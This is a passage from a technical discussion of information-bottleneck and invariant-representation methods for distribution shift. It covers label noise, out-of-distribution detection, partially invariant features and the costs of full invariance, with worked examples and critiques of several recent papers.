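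$$(b-a)^2 + 2\sqrt{\gamma\mu}\,|a| \quad \text{gives} \quad a = \max\big(0,\; b - \sqrt{\gamma\mu}\big).$$

If the digit's class and the label are coded as −1 and 1, a digit whose class matches the label 75% of the time has $b = 0.5$. With $\mu = 0.001$, the network stops using the digit entirely once $\gamma$ reaches 250. If the class always matched the label, this would not happen until $\gamma = 1{,}000$. This effect may have contributed to IB-ERM's chance-level accuracy on AC-CMNIST, though the network there was nonlinear and was trained with a different loss.

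The training data cannot determine how tight the constraint should be. A feature that matches the label 60% of the time in every training environment might do the same in a new environment, or it might match only 40% of the time there. If no other feature is available, using it reduces the loss by 0.029 bits per example in the first case and increases it by 0.088 bits in the second. The training data are identical in both cases, so no validation procedure that uses only those data can determine which bound is right. The threshold $r^{th}$ has a similar problem, because the error that remains after training could be due to label noise or to a stable feature that the model has not found.

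A weight-decay experiment by Zhang and Bottou shows how validation can lead to too much regularization. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 on its features. Slight weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and transferred the features to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered transfer accuracy by only about three points. The experiment changes the labels as well as the images, so it is indirect evidence about invariant learning.

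### Noisy labels

Wrong labels make it harder to choose a bottleneck's strength. Huang, Sun and colleagues argue in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) that a bottleneck resists noise in the input but not in the labels, because its prediction term rewards a representation for fitting the wrong labels too. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric label noise, the variational information bottleneck scored 73.8%, while an ordinary ResNet-34 scored 77.8%. With 50% symmetric noise, the bottleneck failed to train and scored 10.0%, no better than guessing, while the ordinary network scored 79.4%.

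Label noise makes the true class less predictive of the recorded label, but it does not reduce the number of bits needed to store the class. If half of the labels in a balanced ten-class dataset are random, knowing the true class gives 0.90 bits about the recorded label instead of 3.32, but storing the class still takes 3.32 bits. The class is worth keeping only if the compression weight is below about 0.27. Huang and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, so this exact calculation does not explain the collapse. The loose variational bound or the difficulty of early training seems a more likely cause.

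LaT-IB trains one encoder for clean labels and another for noisy ones. After a warm-up on all the data, it selects examples that look clean or mislabelled, uses them to push the two encoders apart, and finally compresses both. On the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, LaT-IB scored 88.0%, against 73.8% for the variational bottleneck. Cleaning the labels with ProMix before applying the variational bottleneck scored higher, at 91.2%. LaT-IB was more robust to small adversarial changes to the images, scoring 64.4% against 52.9% at the mildest setting.

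Huang and colleagues also prove that cleaning first is worse, assuming that both approaches remove noise equally well. The ProMix result suggests that this assumption can fail. Their experiments did not include spurious features that change between environments.

### Information that the training labels do not need

A classifier for tissue samples does not need the information that its input is a tissue sample, since this is true of every training image. That information becomes important when someone gives the classifier a chest X-ray by mistake. Identifying such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is a different task from OOD generalization.

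Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that a bottleneck removes the information that detection needs. They divide the input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$, which are independent of each other. All the training data come from one domain, so the label depends only on $x_y$ there. Their theorem states that a representation $z$ that keeps all the information about the label and minimizes the usual bottleneck objective, $I(x_d, x_y; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$, must have $I(x_d; z) = 0$. The reason is that, for independent features,

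$$I(x_d, x_y; z) \geq I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z).$$

Any information about the domain raises the first term of the objective without helping to predict the label.

The theorem proves less than its name suggests. If the domain features are constant in training, even a representation that copies the whole image has $I(x_d; z) = 0$, because a constant carries no information. Zero mutual information on the training data does not determine how the network will respond to a new domain. The theorem also assumes full compression, which ordinary training may not reach.

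The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, playing cards and yoga poses. Yang and colleagues held out a third of the classes in each dataset as unfamiliar inputs from the same domain, and used other datasets as inputs from outside that domain. The table gives the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages over ten datasets for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, except where the detector uses DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images.

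| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned features | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The proposed remedy, the domain filter, compares a new image with the training images using the frozen DINOv2 features, and rejects the image if it lies further away than 99% of the training images do. A second detector then uses the fine-tuned features to look for new classes among the images that pass.

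The remedy works well, but the fine-tuned features still contain some information about the domain. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in feature space relative to the spread of the training data, gives less than half as many false alarms as a detector based on the classifier's confidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure $I(x_d; z)$ directly, and that a detector may make poor use of the available information.

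A figure in the abstract also needs correction. The abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 53% for a medical classifier shown handwritten digits, but in the detailed results for colon tissue, 53% is the average over eight outside datasets, and the rate for digits is 38.2%.

The filter does badly on a dataset of rocks that is not included in the table. Unusual training images, such as one of a marble countertop, raise the distance threshold so far that many foreign images pass, and the false-alarm rate is 52.5%. Rejecting 2% of the training images instead of 1% lowers the rate to 27.9%.

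### Spurious features that can still help

Some features are worth using even though their relation to the label changes. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* gives an example with two causes of the label:

$$y = x_1 + c^e x_2 + \epsilon, \qquad x_3 = y + \text{noise}.$$

The sign $c^e$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\epsilon$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. IRM keeps only $x_1$, which gives a squared error of $2\sigma^2$. Someone who knows the sign can group the environments by it and apply IRM within each group. This removes $x_3$ but keeps $x_2$, and halves the error to $\sigma^2$. Choosing the wrong group raises the error to $5\sigma^2$, so grouping lowers the average error only if the choice is right more than 75% of the time.

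Words that have different connotations in different communities could behave like $x_2$. The paper proves that grouping can recover such a feature, but only under demanding conditions. An oracle must identify which environments are close to a reference environment, the desired feature's weight must vary less than those of the other unstable features, and at least one training environment must have zero weight on all the other unstable features. If there are 12 features, the oracle allows two differing weights, and the other unstable weights have more than twice as many possible values, the guaranteed probability of success with five environments is about 59%. Without such an oracle, the work needed to find the right groups grows exponentially with the number of environments.

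*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) instead uses unlabelled data from the test environment. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, predicts labels from the stable features, then relies on these predictions to adjust how it uses the unstable ones. The paper proves that this can lead to an optimal predictor as the amount of data grows, if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label.

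AC-CMNIST meets this condition, because the colour depends only on the final label. The digit is right 75% of the time, so if the colour is right with probability $c$, their predictions agree with probability

$$0.75c + 0.25(1-c) = 0.25 + 0.5c.$$

In the test environment, the two agree on 30% of the images, a rate that can be measured without labels. Solving for $c$ gives 0.1, so the colour is wrong 90% of the time, and a classifier that reverses it reaches 90% accuracy instead of 75%. This adjustment would be impossible if the representation had discarded the colour.

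The condition fails if the colour follows the digit and label errors occur afterwards, as in fully informative data with noisy labels. If the colour matched the digit 60% of the time, the formula would give $c = 0.7$, but the true value would be 0.55. The colour would also add no information about the label beyond what the digit provides, so treating it as independent evidence could only make predictions worse.

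### Accuracy against independence from the environment

Some methods go further than IRM and remove every trace of the environment from the representation. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated what this costs. Let $A$ say which of two environments an example comes from, and suppose that the input determines both $A$ and a two-class label. The most information about the label that a representation $Z$ can keep while remaining independent of $A$ is

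$$\max_{Z:\, I(A;Z)=0} I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - \Delta\, H(A),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in the frequency of label 1 between the environments.

If cows make up 30% of the animals in one environment and 70% in an equally large second one, $\Delta$ is 0.4. The representation can then keep at most 0.6 of the 1 bit that identifies the animal. It can reach this limit by identifying 60% of the animals correctly and giving the rest a blank code. The blanks are all camels in the first environment and all cows in the second, so each code is equally common in both. A representation that identifies every animal must contain at least $I(A;Y)$, here 0.12 bits, about the environment.

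This limit does not apply to IRM or IB-IRM, which do not require independence from the environment. It also applies to the average risk over the training environments, so it does not rule out lower risk in a new one. Zhao and colleagues derive a similar limit for regression, where requiring independence from the environment results in a squared error of at least $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and $A$.

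### The worst-case defence of compression

For someone who needs a guarantee against arbitrary shifts, discarding spurious features is the right choice. In the example with the changing sign, consider the prediction $x_1 + bx_2$. Its error is $\sigma^2\big[1 + (c^e - b)^2\big]$, so the worst case over both signs is

$$\sigma^2\big[1 + (1+|b|)^2\big],$$

which is lowest at $b = 0$. Any reliance on $x_2$ makes the worst case worse. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* accepts this point and gives up the worst-case objective in return for better performance when something is known about the test environment.

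The choice depends on how harmful a rare failure would be. If the sign is 1 in 90% of environments, $b = 0.8$ minimizes the average error, lowering it from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.36\sigma^2$, but raises the worst-case error to $4.24\sigma^2$. Stable Feature Boosting avoids this choice because it sets the weight using data from the test environment.

The worst-case argument supports removing spurious features, but an entropy constraint also penalizes invariant ones. In the shape and texture example, if some allowed environments hide the shape and others hide the texture, a model that keeps only one feature has a worst-case error of 50%, while a model that keeps both has a worst-case error of zero.
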